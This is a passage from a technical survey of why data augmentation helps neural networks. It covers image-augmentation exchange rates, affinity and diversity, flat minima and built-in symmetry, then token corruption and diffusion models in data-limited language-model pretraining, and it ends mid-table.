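Researchers have three main explanations for why augmentation improves accuracy. The transformed images may act as extra data, training on them may make the network invariant to the transformations, or the random draws may add noise to the gradient steps, which some researchers believe leads training to solutions that generalize better.

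The three explanations lead to different predictions. If augmentation helps only by supplying extra data, enough real images should replace it. If it helps only by teaching invariance, a network that is invariant by design should do just as well without it. If it helps only by adding noise to training, the gain should shrink when each step averages over many views of an image, because averaging reduces the noise without changing the augmented risk. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) examined all three in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, and later experiments have confirmed some of their results and contradicted others.

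### How many real images an augmentation is worth

Geiping and colleagues define the exchange rate of an augmentation as the number of extra real images that would raise accuracy by the same amount. Measuring it takes far more real images than a small training set contains, so they used CINIC-10, a larger substitute for CIFAR-10, and kept 193,523 training images after removing duplicates and CIFAR-10's own images. They trained a ResNet-18 without augmentation on random subsets of 1,000 to 192,000 images, and then trained it with each augmentation. Every run took 60,000 steps on minibatches of 128, and they ran each main experiment at least five times.

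Accuracy rose with the number of images $x$ along a curve close to a power law,

$$f(x)=a\,x^{-c}+b$$

with fitted constants $a$, $b$ and $c$. When $a$ is negative and $c$ positive, the curve climbs towards a ceiling of $b$. If $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the curve without augmentation and $f_{\text{aug}}$ the curve with it, the exchange rate is

$$v(x)=f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\big)-x$$

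The inverse function gives the number of unaugmented images needed to reach a given accuracy. Suppose a network reaches 90% accuracy with 50,000 augmented images and would need 150,000 images to do so without augmentation. The exchange rate at 50,000 is then the difference, 100,000 images.

That is roughly what TrivialAugment achieved in combination with flips and crops. With 50,000 real images, it helped as much as adding about 100,000 more, the highest peak among the plotted augmentations, but its benefit also faded fastest as real images accumulated. Random horizontal flips matched about 42,000 extra images at a similar dataset size, yet they kept helping up to about 350,000 real images. A transformation that fits the data slightly wrong does more harm as the data grow, like the sign flips that stopped helping at 140 draws.

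The figure of 350,000 is an extrapolation, since the dataset has fewer than 200,000 images and both fitted curves run well past the last measurement. The peak for TrivialAugment lies inside the measured range but is also uncertain. In a separate calculation at 48,000 images, Geiping and colleagues interpolated between the measured accuracies instead of using the fitted curves, and the same policy made the training set worth about four times its size, or 144,000 extra images, which is at the very end of the reference runs. Changing the step budget or the formula for the curve also changed the amounts but not the overall pattern.

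Augmentation can reduce the effective size of a training set. On MNIST, random horizontal flips made 48,000 digits worth only about 19,000 unflipped ones. On EMNIST, which contains handwritten letters, they made 48,000 characters worth fewer than 8,000. The benefit also depends on the network. With TrivialAugment, flips and crops, 48,000 CINIC-10 images were worth about four times as many unaugmented images to the ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights, but only 2.5 times as many to a ResNet-8 with 78,000. The smaller network probably gains less because it has less capacity to memorise its training set.

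Kua and Song found the same decline on CIFAR-10 when they trained a ResNet-18 on a fraction of the real images, with and without one transformed copy of each.

| Share of real images | Real images only | With transformed copies | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.20% | 87.25% | 3.05 |
| 40% | 90.24% | 91.35% | 1.11 |
| 60% | 92.50% | 93.36% | 0.86 |
| 80% | 93.76% | 94.24% | 0.48 |
| 100% | 94.85% | 95.11% | 0.26 |

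By interpolation between the rows, adding the copies helped about as much as adding 50% more real images at the smallest size and 11% more at the 80% share. These figures understate the total benefit of augmentation, because all the runs also used the usual random flips and crops.

*Equally Critical* (2025), which compares training strategies, also varied the number of images per class. Under one strategy, random resized crops beat colour jitter and mixup at every dataset size. Under another, every augmentation helped when images were scarce, but the choice between them stopped mattering when images were abundant.

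### Test images from a different source

The exchange rate depends on the test distribution as well as the training set. Geiping and colleagues tested the CINIC-10 networks on CIFAR-10, whose images were processed slightly differently. Training on 48,000 images with TrivialAugment, flips and crops gave the same accuracy as training on about 7.6 times as many without augmentation, again by extrapolation. On CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with added blur, noise and other corruptions, accuracy with TrivialAugment was above the ceiling $b$ of the unaugmented curve. The inverse function therefore had no value, and according to the fitted curve, no number of extra CINIC-10 images would have matched that accuracy.

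Adding more clean photographs supplies few blurred or noisy images, while the strong policies distort colours and resample pixels, which probably resembles some of the corruptions. Flips and crops don't, and on CIFAR-10-C a network trained with them on 48,000 images did only as well as one trained without them on 12,000. An augmentation can therefore beat more real data when the test images come from outside P, but only if its distortions prepare the network for them.

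### Fixed copies instead of fresh draws

Drawing a fresh view of an image each time it is used mixes two effects, because the views differ from real images and there are many of them. To separate the two, Geiping and colleagues replaced each image with a fixed number of transformed copies made before training. The table gives the effective size of a 48,000-image set as a multiple of its actual size. Entries of 4.00 lie at the end of the reference runs and are extrapolations.

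| Augmentation | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies | 32 copies | Fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 0.99 | 1.55 | 1.79 | 1.84 | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| Vertical flips | 0.68 | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Horizontal flips and crops | 0.99 | 1.93 | 2.94 | 3.72 | 4.00 | 3.79 |
| TrivialAugment, flips and crops | 0.70 | 1.31 | 1.98 | 2.86 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

When one augmented copy replaces each original, the number of images stays the same, so only the shift in distribution can change the set's value. One TrivialAugment copy per image reduced that value by 30%, whereas one randomly flipped copy hardly changed it. With two TrivialAugment copies per image, the set was more valuable than the originals.

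Geiping and colleagues conclude that a few copies produce most of the extra data that augmentation provides. This holds for mild transformations at this training-set size. Four copies gave about 90% of the gain from fresh flips and 70% of the gain from fresh flips and crops. With TrivialAugment, four copies gave only a third of the gain and eight gave just over 60%. This is expected because TrivialAugment can make many more different views.

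Adding the mirror image of every photograph helped as much as enlarging the set to 1.89 times its size with new photographs, so each mirror image was almost nine tenths as useful as a new photograph. The formula for the effective number of examples, $nk/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ with $k=2$, gives this result only if the correlation between a model's losses on a photograph and on its mirror image is about 0.06. For a typical network, the correlation is almost certainly higher. Mirror images must therefore also change which function training picks, in addition to making the estimate of the average loss more precise.

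### Affinity and diversity

In earlier experiments on CIFAR-10, Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020, *Affinity and Diversity*) transformed each training image once and used that fixed copy throughout training. For almost every transformation, accuracy was lower than without augmentation, and the few gains, all from crops, were within the margin of error. The researchers also proposed two measures to explain which augmentations work.

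The affinity of an augmentation measures how well a network trained without it classifies transformed images compared with the originals. We train a network on unaltered images and measure its accuracy on validation images before and after transforming each of them once. Affinity is the accuracy afterwards minus the accuracy before, so a fall from 90% to 75% gives an affinity of −15 points. It estimates the shift term $R(f)-R_\tau(f)$ from the earlier decomposition of the gap, using the zero-one loss for this network.

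The diversity of an augmentation is the final training loss of a network trained with it. This is the augmented risk at the end of training, so an augmentation has high diversity if its views are hard to fit.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured affinity and diversity for 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet. Neither measure alone predicted accuracy. Some augmentations with an affinity below −15 points, such as rotating half of the images by 45 degrees, still raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than 2 points over the 89.7% without augmentation. Among augmentations with similar affinity, those with higher diversity generally did better, and among those with similar diversity, higher affinity consistently helped.

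The result qualifies the argument that augmentation works by making Q resemble P. Unaltered images have a perfect affinity of zero but add nothing new. New real photographs would have both zero affinity and high diversity, and augmentations fall short on at least one of these measures.

The measures are better at explaining results than at saving work, since computing diversity requires a full training run, which would reveal the accuracy anyway. Higher diversity also isn't always better. An augmentation that blacked out every image would have a very high training loss, and so high diversity, but would teach the network nothing. Geiping and colleagues also cite Marcu and Prugel-Bennett, who found that how much an augmentation deforms the data distribution doesn't measure its value.

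Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found further evidence for the extra-data explanation by stopping augmentations partway through training. Mirroring every image adds no variety, but when they stopped mirroring at the right time, the network began to see the original images, which were new to it, and ended up more accurate than a network trained throughout with random flips. Turning every image upside down throughout training cut accuracy by almost 50%, but doing so for only the first third of training led to higher final accuracy than training without augmentation.

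### Several views per batch

Fresh draws also make the gradient noisier. Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, tested whether this noise helps. Instead of one view of each image in the minibatch, they drew $m$ views and averaged the losses:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(f(\tau_{\theta_j}(x)),t\big)$$

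The average gradient is the same for any number $m$ of augmented views per image, but the noise from the choice of views shrinks as $m$ grows. The number of different images per step was kept constant, so the minibatch grew with $m$, and the learning rate and number of epochs were retuned for each $m$.

| Network and dataset | No augmentation | 1 view per image | Many views per image |
|---|---|---|---|
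| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 61.4% | 74.1% | 74.3% (16 views) |
| ResNet-50 variant, ImageNet | – | 77.9% | 78.4% (8 views) |

On CIFAR-100, augmentation raised accuracy by nearly 13 points. Using 16 views per image removed most of the view noise, so if noise had caused the gain, accuracy should have dropped towards the unaugmented 61.4%. It rose slightly instead. The best run with 16 views computed eight times as many gradients as the best run with one view, but the extra computation doesn't weaken the evidence against noise as the cause.

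Fort and colleagues also held the minibatch size fixed, so that more views meant fewer different images. With minibatches of 1,024 on CIFAR-100, four views per image raised accuracy from 72.1% to 73.7% with the same number of steps and computation. The gain is surprising because views of the same image have similar gradients, which increases the total noise in each step. They conclude that noise from the choice of images helps and noise from the choice of views hurts. They suspect that view noise makes training unstable at the large learning rates that give the best results.

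### Gradient noise and flat minima

Geiping and colleagues view the noise more favourably. They paused a CIFAR-10 network's training at regular intervals and measured how much its gradient varied between random minibatches. Early in training, the gradient varied more without augmentation. Later, as the network fitted its training images, the variation faded without augmentation but persisted with random augmentation. This is probably because an image's gradient vanishes once the network fits the image almost perfectly, and fitting every augmented view that well is much harder.

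They also measured how flat the loss is around the final weights. Many researchers associate flat minima with good performance on new data. The measure is the average distance, adjusted for the size of each filter, the weights can move in a random direction before the loss on unaltered images reaches 1.0. A larger distance means a flatter minimum.

| How training used the views | Flips and crops: gradient variation | Flips and crops: flatness | With TrivialAugment: gradient variation | With TrivialAugment: flatness |
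|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh view at a time | 24.7 | 16.3 | 31.3 | 20.1 |
| Several fresh views in each batch | 15.7 | 11.9 | 25.5 | 16.1 |
| Four fixed views | 13.6 | 10.1 | 22.7 | 16.3 |
| Four fixed views, all in each batch | 10.3 | 8.2 | 14.1 | 10.4 |

Without augmentation, the variation was 13.2 and the flatness was 11.4. Minima were generally flatter when there was more variation late in training. Larger training sets also made the minima flatter, and strong augmentation achieved this flatness with fewer images. Geiping and colleagues therefore argue that random augmentation flattens the loss, a benefit beyond invariance.

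In these runs, lower gradient variation and flatter minima accompanied the gain from augmentation, but they can't explain most of it. Four fixed views of flips and crops left gradient variation at about the unaugmented level and made the minimum slightly sharper. Yet on CINIC-10, four fixed views of the same kind made the training set as useful as one almost three times its size. Putting several views in each batch also reduced flatness, although Fort and colleagues found that it raises accuracy. With MobileNet V2, a smaller network, flips and crops on CIFAR-100 gave the same gradient variation and flatness as no augmentation. TrivialAugment's minima were flat at every training-set size, but their flatness did not track the number of extra images the augmentation was worth.

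Yoo and Yoon (2025) argue on theoretical grounds, in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, that augmentation should produce flat minima. They show that, under certain conditions, a small change to the input has the same effect on the output as some small change to the weights. A network with a low loss on everything in a small ball around each image should therefore keep a low loss when its weights change slightly. In their experiments, augmentations that often produce images close to the original improved robustness to several kinds of distribution shift more consistently than those that rarely do.

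The theorem requires an augmentation that gives positive density to every point in the ball. Gaussian noise meets this requirement, but flips and crops do not. Yoo and Yoon's bound on the test error is also too loose to use. It includes a term that grows with the number of weights, and for a ResNet-18 trained on 50,000 examples this term is above 12 even under generous assumptions.

### Networks that are flip-invariant by design

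To test the invariance explanation, Geiping and colleagues built three kinds of network that give exactly the same output for an image and its mirror image. One averages its predictions over the two orientations in both training and use. Another uses a fixed rule to choose one orientation before the image enters the network. The third constrains its filters so that mirroring doesn't change the output.

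All three invariant networks, trained without augmentation, did better than an ordinary ResNet-18 also trained without it. But an ordinary ResNet-18 trained with random flips beat them on small and medium training sets. The invariant networks caught up as the training set grew. Since they are perfectly invariant from the start, learned invariance alone can't explain the advantage of augmentation on small datasets.

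A possible reason comes from the squared-loss identity, which splits the augmented loss into the loss of the average output and the variance between views. A network that averages its predictions trains only on the first term, so its errors on the two orientations can cancel. Augmentation also penalizes the variance, which pushes the network to be right on each view separately.

In another experiment, Geiping and colleagues used transformations unrelated to the variation in the test data. They took one photograph from each CIFAR-10 class and created ten new classes, each made up of one photograph at every possible angle. The network had to recognise each photograph at angles that were not in the training set. Flips and crops create images with zero probability under P, because no rotation can mirror or crop a photograph. Both still lowered the test error, and crops, which produce many more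 different views, lowered it much more than flips.

The network didn't need to ignore flips or crops to solve this task, so the benefit must come from something other than matching a symmetry of the data. The labels still stayed correct, since a cropped photograph clearly belongs to one of the ten classes. The task is also far from ordinary classification because it has only ten underlying photographs.

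### Quarter turns built into the network

More recent experiments with rotation suggest the opposite. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, modified ConvNeXt so that it applies each filter in four orientations. Turning the image by 90 degrees then only reorders the four groups of hidden features. One version passes all four groups to the classifier, so its output can still depend on the image's orientation. Another version first combines the groups into features that are invariant to quarter turns, which makes the whole network invariant to them.

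They trained these networks from scratch on nine datasets of 3,300 to 262,000 images, and compared them with an ordinary ConvNeXt, with and without random quarter turns. Every run used horizontal flips and crops. The table gives accuracy averaged over classes.

| Network | Mean of nine datasets | Aircraft photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.3% | 29.1% | 83.2% |
| Ordinary, with random quarter turns | 49.5% | 16.0% | 82.5% |
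| Invariant to quarter turns | 62.5% | 48.6% | 84.4% |
| Equivariant to quarter turns | 67.5% | 57.0% | 85.0% |

Random quarter turns reduced accuracy by almost 8 points on average, while building the symmetry into the network raised it by about 10. The equivariant network's advantage fell by 9.7 points for every tenfold increase in training images, and the fitted line reaches zero at about 267,000 images. The fit compares nine different datasets, not subsets of a single one, so differences in difficulty may account for part of the trend.

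Geiping and colleagues found that augmentation beats built-in invariance on small datasets, and Hölzl and colleagues found the opposite. The choice of transformations explains much of the difference. A mirrored photograph is about as common as the original, while an aircraft lying on its side almost never appears. Hölzl and colleagues tested how well transformed images can be detected, as Lawrence and colleagues had, and the test identified turned aircraft with 87.6% accuracy, about the best score possible. Random quarter turns therefore devote much of the training to pictures that the test set never includes, and they make the network less likely to use orientation as a clue.

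The equivariant network can still use orientation as a clue. When Hölzl and colleagues replaced its classifier's separate weights for the four orientations with their average, accuracy fell by 9.2 points. The gain from building in rotation equivariance had no clear relation to how rotationally symmetric a dataset was. It was largest for aircraft, which are almost always upright, and among the smallest for tissue slides, which have no natural orientation. So the benefit probably comes from reusing filters across orientations, which reduces the number of weights from 50 million to 8 million, and not from making the final answer invariant.

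Results on molecules are mixed. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) reports that on QM9, a collection of small molecules, the error of an equivariant network fell faster with more data than that of the same network trained with random rotations. But with few examples the augmented network was sometimes better, as in the experiments with flips.

Theory predicts that a network invariant to a group of $n$ rotations needs $n$ times fewer examples. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tried to measure this reduction on an artificial task with a known symmetry. On a scale where the theory predicts 1, the estimate was 1.28, with an interval from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repeat with more closely spaced training-set sizes gave −0.82. The measurement is too uncertain to confirm the theory. It was clearer that building in rotations by the wrong angle was worse than building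 in none.

Adly also found that a network trained on all the rotated copies matched the invariant network exactly if it averaged its predictions over the rotations at test time. They matched because Adly's augmented network averaged its outputs over the copies before computing the loss, which is the same computation the invariant network does. Ordinary augmentation averages the losses instead, so the match is little evidence of how that method compares with built-in invariance.

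### What augmented networks learn

An augmented network can behave almost equivariantly without identifying two views as showing the same thing. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (Nowara, Rackers and colleagues, 2025) compares VoxMol, a convolutional network trained with random rotations, with a network that is equivariant by design. Both networks represent a molecule as a three-dimensional grid of densities and are trained to remove noise from it.

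Nowara and colleagues extend the squared-loss identity to measure equivariance. They rotate each output back to the original orientation, then split the loss into the error of the average output and the variance among the rotated-back outputs, which is zero for a perfectly equivariant network. When trained with rotations, VoxMol reconstructed rotated molecules consistently, even with 1% of the 1.1 million training molecules. The test is not demanding, since a version trained without rotations also did fairly well. The hidden features for the same molecule at different angles differed considerably, though less than without augmentation. Nowara and colleagues conclude that the network learned parallel representations of the same molecule, which may be why it needs so many weights.

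Generating new molecules from a given one was harder. The table shows the percentage of stable molecules when the starting molecule kept its orientation and when the researchers rotated it.

| Network | Weights | Original orientation | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxMol with rotations | 111 million | 72% | 71% |
| VoxMol without rotations | 111 million | 66% | 61% |
| Smaller VoxMol with rotations | 7 million | 53% | 49% |
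| Equivariant by design | 0.5 million | 41% | 41% |

The equivariant network was much smaller because it was slow to train. An epoch took 90 minutes, against two hours for the largest VoxMol, so the comparison is fairer in computing time than in size. Its molecules were also more varied, with 95% unique, compared with 57% for the largest VoxMol.

Augmentation can make hidden features change predictably with a transformation (equivariance) as well as ignore it (invariance). *SEIS* (2026) introduces separate scores for the two properties. In a classifier, training with geometric transformations raised the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62. In networks that compress an image and then reconstruct a spatial output, augmentation raised both scores in the compressing half but mainly equivariance in the reconstructing half, which needs information about position.

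Augmentation also changes how a network represents ordinary images. He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, recorded the hidden features of 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 test images in networks trained with different augmentations, giving a cloud of 10,000 points for each network. They compared two clouds by shifting, scaling and rotating one to match the other as closely as possible, then measuring the remaining difference. The cloud moved smoothly as the augmentation became stronger, and different augmentations moved it in different directions. Weak augmentation changed the features about as much as a different random initialisation did, while strong augmentation changed them more. Combining several networks' predictions helped more when their augmentations had moved the features further apart.

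These measurements support the idea that augmentation changes which function the model learns, beyond just reducing overfitting. They don't show which feature changes raise accuracy.

### Larger models and datasets

Geiping and colleagues repeated their curve fits with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and power laws again described the results well. They note that ImageNet is not ideal for measuring exchange rates, because finding how many extra images an augmentation of the full dataset is worth would require training unaugmented networks on a much larger comparable dataset.

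Pretraining changed the result for quarter turns. When Hölzl and colleagues first trained the networks on ImageNet and then adapted them to the nine datasets, the ordinary ConvNeXt averaged 84.5% and the equivariant one, which had only a sixth as many weights, averaged 81.6%. Pretraining helped the ordinary network most on the datasets where built-in equivariance had helped most without pretraining. This suggests that a large amount of real data can teach a network much of what built-in symmetry provides.

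Researchers disagree about whether augmentation can replace built-in symmetry at scale. Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026) describe both sides in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*. Gerken and co-workers found that large, sufficiently augmented networks matched equivariant ones at classifying spherical images, while Brehmer and co-workers found that equivariant networks beat augmented ones at every computing budget they tried. The task seems to matter, since classification needs only invariance while segmentation needs equivariance. Nowara and colleagues note that when segmenting spherical images, equivariant networks kept a significant lead over augmented ones even with larger models and datasets.

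Averaging the predictions of several networks trained with augmentation can bring them closer to exact symmetry. Rotating the input of a suitable network has the same effect as keeping the input and rotating the weights the other way, apart from a matching rotation of the output. Standard random initialisation makes a set of weights and its rotated version equally likely, and training on every rotation keeps them equally likely. The trained networks' average prediction over all possible initialisations is therefore exactly equivariant, even though each network alone is not.

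Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so Huang and colleagues average the weights of a single network at several points late in training. They prove, for infinitely wide networks, that this brings a network trained with augmentation closer to equivariance, by more than the general improvement from averaging would explain. They found the same effect in experiments on five image datasets and a set of molecules. Ordinary augmented training therefore leaves some asymmetry, which averaging can remove without new images.

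The clearest large-scale test of whether augmentation helps by adding data or by enforcing invariance comes from self-supervised learning, which uses no labels. In many self-supervised methods, augmentation does both. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) introduces a setting that keeps the added variety but doesn't enforce invariance to the transformations. Its experiments with a large vision transformer indicate that the number of training samples matters most. With a large enough dataset, cropping without resizing or colour changes was enough for very high performance in classification, depth estimation and segmentation. This kind of training has no target to preserve, so the result carries over to labelled data only by analogy, but it agrees with the results from the small classifiers, where most of the gain came from seeing more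 different images.

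## Language models trained many times over the same text

Developers of language models have usually had enough text to train a model on each document only about once, so augmentation was of little use. That may change, because web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation spent on training grows fourfold a year, according to estimates cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). A developer with more computation than text can build a larger model or train on the same text again, and either can lead to overfitting.

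### Next-token prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. An autoregressive model takes the tokens so far, called the prefix, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its training loss on a text $x_1,\dots,x_L$ is the cross-entropy

$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\ln p_f(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

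The prefix is the input and the next token is the target, so every position in the text supplies an example. A loss of 4.0 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1.8%.

A long prefix hardly ever occurs twice in a corpus, so a large network can learn to recognise the passage and recall what came next. Suppose people continue "She poured a cup of" with "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40%, but this passage continues with "tea". Every pass over the text pushes the probability of "tea" towards 1. A model that gives "tea" 0.99 and "coffee" 0.01 has a training loss of 0.01 here, but its average loss on new continuations of the phrase is 1.85. Predicting 0.6 and 0.4 would give an average loss of 0.67.

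The loss on held-out text (validation loss) falls for some epochs and then rises while the training loss keeps falling. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs at a fixed model size, and larger models reached it earlier. Kim and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens and found that a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of epochs and the learning rate for each.

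### Corrupting the prefix and keeping the target

Three random transformations of text leave the targets clean:

- Token masking replaces each input token, with some probability, by a special mask symbol that never occurs in ordinary text.
- Random token replacement swaps the token for one drawn at random from the vocabulary.
- Token dropout blanks the list of numbers through which a token enters the network, usually by setting it to zero.

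If $\tilde x$ is the corrupted text, the loss at position $t$ becomes $-\ln p_f(x_t\mid \tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_{t-1})$. In "The capital of France is Paris", masking "France" changes only the later predictions. The network still has to predict "France" from "The capital of".

Random masking gives a text far more views than cropping gives an image. With 2,048 tokens and a masking rate of 15%, each pass masks about 307 positions, and the same pattern almost never repeats. As with crops, the number of views is a poor measure of how useful they are.

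### Whether the next token is still right

If random replacement turns "The capital of France is" into "The capital of Peru is", the kept target "Paris" is wrong. But a uniform draw from a large vocabulary seldom produces another country. It usually produces a prompt like "The capital of teapot is", which has no correct continuation.

Masking does less harm. After "The capital of ___ is", "Paris" is one of many possible answers, and a network that sees many such sentences learns to spread its probability over capitals according to how often they come up. That is the true distribution given the visible tokens. The mask removes information without adding false information, and since the mask symbol never appears when the model is used, the harm is limited to training time spent on unrealistic prefixes.

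With replacement, the network cannot always tell a corrupted token from a real one. The effect is easy to calculate for a bigram model, which predicts the next token from the previous one alone. Let $r$ be the replacement rate, $p(y)$ the share of token $y$ in the text and $s(y)$ the probability that a replacement is $y$. Some of the $y$'s that the model sees are real and the others have nothing to do with what follows, so the best prediction under the augmented distribution is

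$$\frac{(1-r)\,p(y)\,p(t\mid y)+r\,s(y)\,p(t)}{(1-r)\,p(y)+r\,s(y)}$$

If each token is chosen as a replacement as often as it occurs in real text, so that $s=p$, this reduces to $(1-r)\,p(t\mid y)+r\,p(t)$. Older models based on word counts used the same mixture, called interpolation smoothing, to avoid relying too much on rare counts. *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) derived the connection and used it to design better noise, with gains in language modelling and translation. *Induced Model Matching* (2024) confirms this case but argues that noising only the context is justifiable in just a few cases.

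Uniform replacement is one of the cases where the smoothing goes wrong. At a rate of 15%, the overall frequencies $p(t)$ get a weight of only 0.2% for a token 100 times more common than average, but 95% for a token 100 times rarer than average, because nearly every copy of the rare token in the augmented text is a replacement. A bigram model would learn almost nothing about what follows rare tokens, and more text would not help. A transformer uses the whole prefix and can often detect that a replacement doesn't belong, so its bias should be much smaller.

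### Corruptions compared on a small model

In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million weights on 75 million tokens of web text, about a fortieth of the usual amount for that size. They ran each variant for 100 epochs or more and measured validation loss on clean text. The table gives the lowest loss each variant reached.

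| Change to training | Targets | Lowest validation loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Next token | 4.015 | 16 |
| Random replacement, 5% | Next token | 3.912 | 20 |
| Random replacement, 15% | Next token | 3.841 | 28 |
| Random replacement, 30% | Next token | 3.865 | 44 |
| Masking, 15% | Next token | 3.910 | 28 |
| Masking, 30% | Next token | 3.923 | 40 |
| Fill-in-the-middle, half of the texts | Next token in a new order | 3.947 | 16 |
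| Right to left, half of the texts | Previous token | 3.910 | 32 |
| Offset of up to 5 tokens | A token further on | 3.870 | 60 |
| Right to left and offset | Changed | 3.841 | 44 |
| Right to left, offset and 5% replacement | Changed | 3.805 | 68 |

Random replacement worked better than masking at the same rate, even though its targets were less reliable. Chen and colleagues suggest that a wrong but ordinary-looking token is harder to handle than an obvious gap, and that mask symbols make the training text less like the text the model sees in use. Corrupting the tokens delayed overfitting and lowered the minimum validation loss, but every variant eventually overfitted.

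Fill-in-the-middle moves a middle section of the text to the end, so the model sees both sides before predicting that section. Chen and colleagues report no benefit, although the method's lowest loss was 3.947, compared with 4.015 for the baseline. The rest of the loss curve supports their conclusion better, since the loss started rising at epoch 16, as the baseline's did, and was above the baseline's by epoch 40.

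The best combination is not purely target-preserving. Right-to-left training reverses half of the texts, so that the target is the previous token. Offset prediction asks for the token $i$ places ahead, with $i$ between 1 and 5 and a probability proportional to $e^{-(i-1)}$, which makes $i=1$ in about 64% of texts. Only about 32% of the texts thus keep the ordinary task of predicting the next token from left to right. (An extra token at the start of each text states the direction and the offset, so these altered targets are correct answers to a different question.)

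Replacement alone accounts for 0.174 of the total reduction of 0.210, but the contributions are not additive. Reversal and offset reached the same 3.841 without corruption. Adding 15% replacement to offset prediction gave 3.995, hardly better than the baseline. Predicting several tokens ahead depends on an intact recent context, and the last five tokens are all intact only 44% of the time at 15% replacement, compared with 77% at 5%. This may be why the lower rate worked in the combination.

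On five multiple-choice benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 41.0% to 42.5% with 15% replacement and to 42.9% with the best combination. Offset prediction alone scored 43.3%, but Chen and colleagues consider the scores too noisy to rank the methods.

*Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a more extreme setting, training for 32 epochs on a Korean corpus of 7.4 million tokens. For a model with 134 million weights, replacement lowered the minimum loss from 4.97 to 4.84 and the final loss from 7.80 to 6.42. For a model with 336 million weights, the minimum fell only from 4.89 to 4.83. Each figure comes from a single run, and even with replacement the loss ended far above its minimum.

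Another way to vary both inputs and targets is to cut the same text into different tokens on each pass. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), this lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte after 16 passes. Switching the random cutting off for the last fifth of training lowered the loss slightly further on average. Switching it off for the last half was worse than leaving it on, because the loss fell briefly and then climbed from 1.225 to 1.364. The model evidently began to memorise the text soon after the switch.

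### Diffusion language models as augmentation

Masked diffusion language models are trained on randomly corrupted text. Each time a text is used, the training procedure draws a masking rate $r$ between 0 and 1, masks each token with probability $r$, and trains the network to predict the masked tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To generate text, the model starts from a sequence of masks and fills them in over several steps. The training targets are always original tokens, but which tokens are targets changes with every pass.

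Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, compared autoregressive and diffusion language models trained on 100 million tokens. The best autoregressive model reached a validation loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. They regard the diffusion models' random masking as implicit data augmentation.

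In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of the masks from that of the rest of the diffusion method. They trained models with 0.6 billion weights on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. One autoregressive model received inputs corrupted at the random rates used in diffusion training but still predicted tokens from left to right. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

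| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain autoregressive | 46.83% |
| Autoregressive, diffusion-style token dropout | 47.98% |
| Diffusion | 48.08% |
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 49.95% |
| Autoregressive, feed-forward dropout of 0.1 | 51.30% |

Token dropout alone produced 1.15 of diffusion's 1.25-point gain, and the two validation losses were nearly identical, which suggests that the benefit of diffusion comes mostly from the corrupted inputs. In the last row, ordinary dropout on the hidden features of the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, raised accuracy by 4.5 points. Rates of 0.1 and 0.3 both worked well, but 0.5 was too high. Dropout on the attention weights, which set how much information a position takes from each earlier one, kept the validation loss from rising but barely improved the benchmark results.

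Prabhudesai and colleagues tried attention dropout at 25%, 50% and 75%, and token masking at several rates, on autoregressive models with 140 million weights trained for 50 epochs. None of these settings improved the validation loss. The models still overfitted and performed far worse than the best diffusion model.

Changing the order of the tokens did help. The model predicted the tokens of each text in one of $N$ fixed orders, the first of which was left to right. The other orders came from adding random noise to the position numbers and sorting, so they ranged from light to heavier shuffles. With $N=16$, a model with 278 million weights came close to the diffusion model after 100 epochs, even though the test used ordinary left-to-right text. Like Chen and colleagues' reversed texts, these shuffles change the targets.

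### Why the experiments disagree

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, ran a third version of the test and got a result in between. Masking 10% of the inputs of an autoregressive model clearly helped, heavy masking made performance collapse, and dropout on hidden units also helped. Neither caught up with diffusion. The table compares the four settings. (Prabhudesai and colleagues do not state the corpus size for this particular test, so the table assumes the 100 million tokens of their main comparison.)

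| Experiment | Weights | Distinct tokens | Weights per token | Input corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 150 million | 75 million | 2 | Helped, then overfitted |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | 140 million | 100 million | 1.4 | Did not help |
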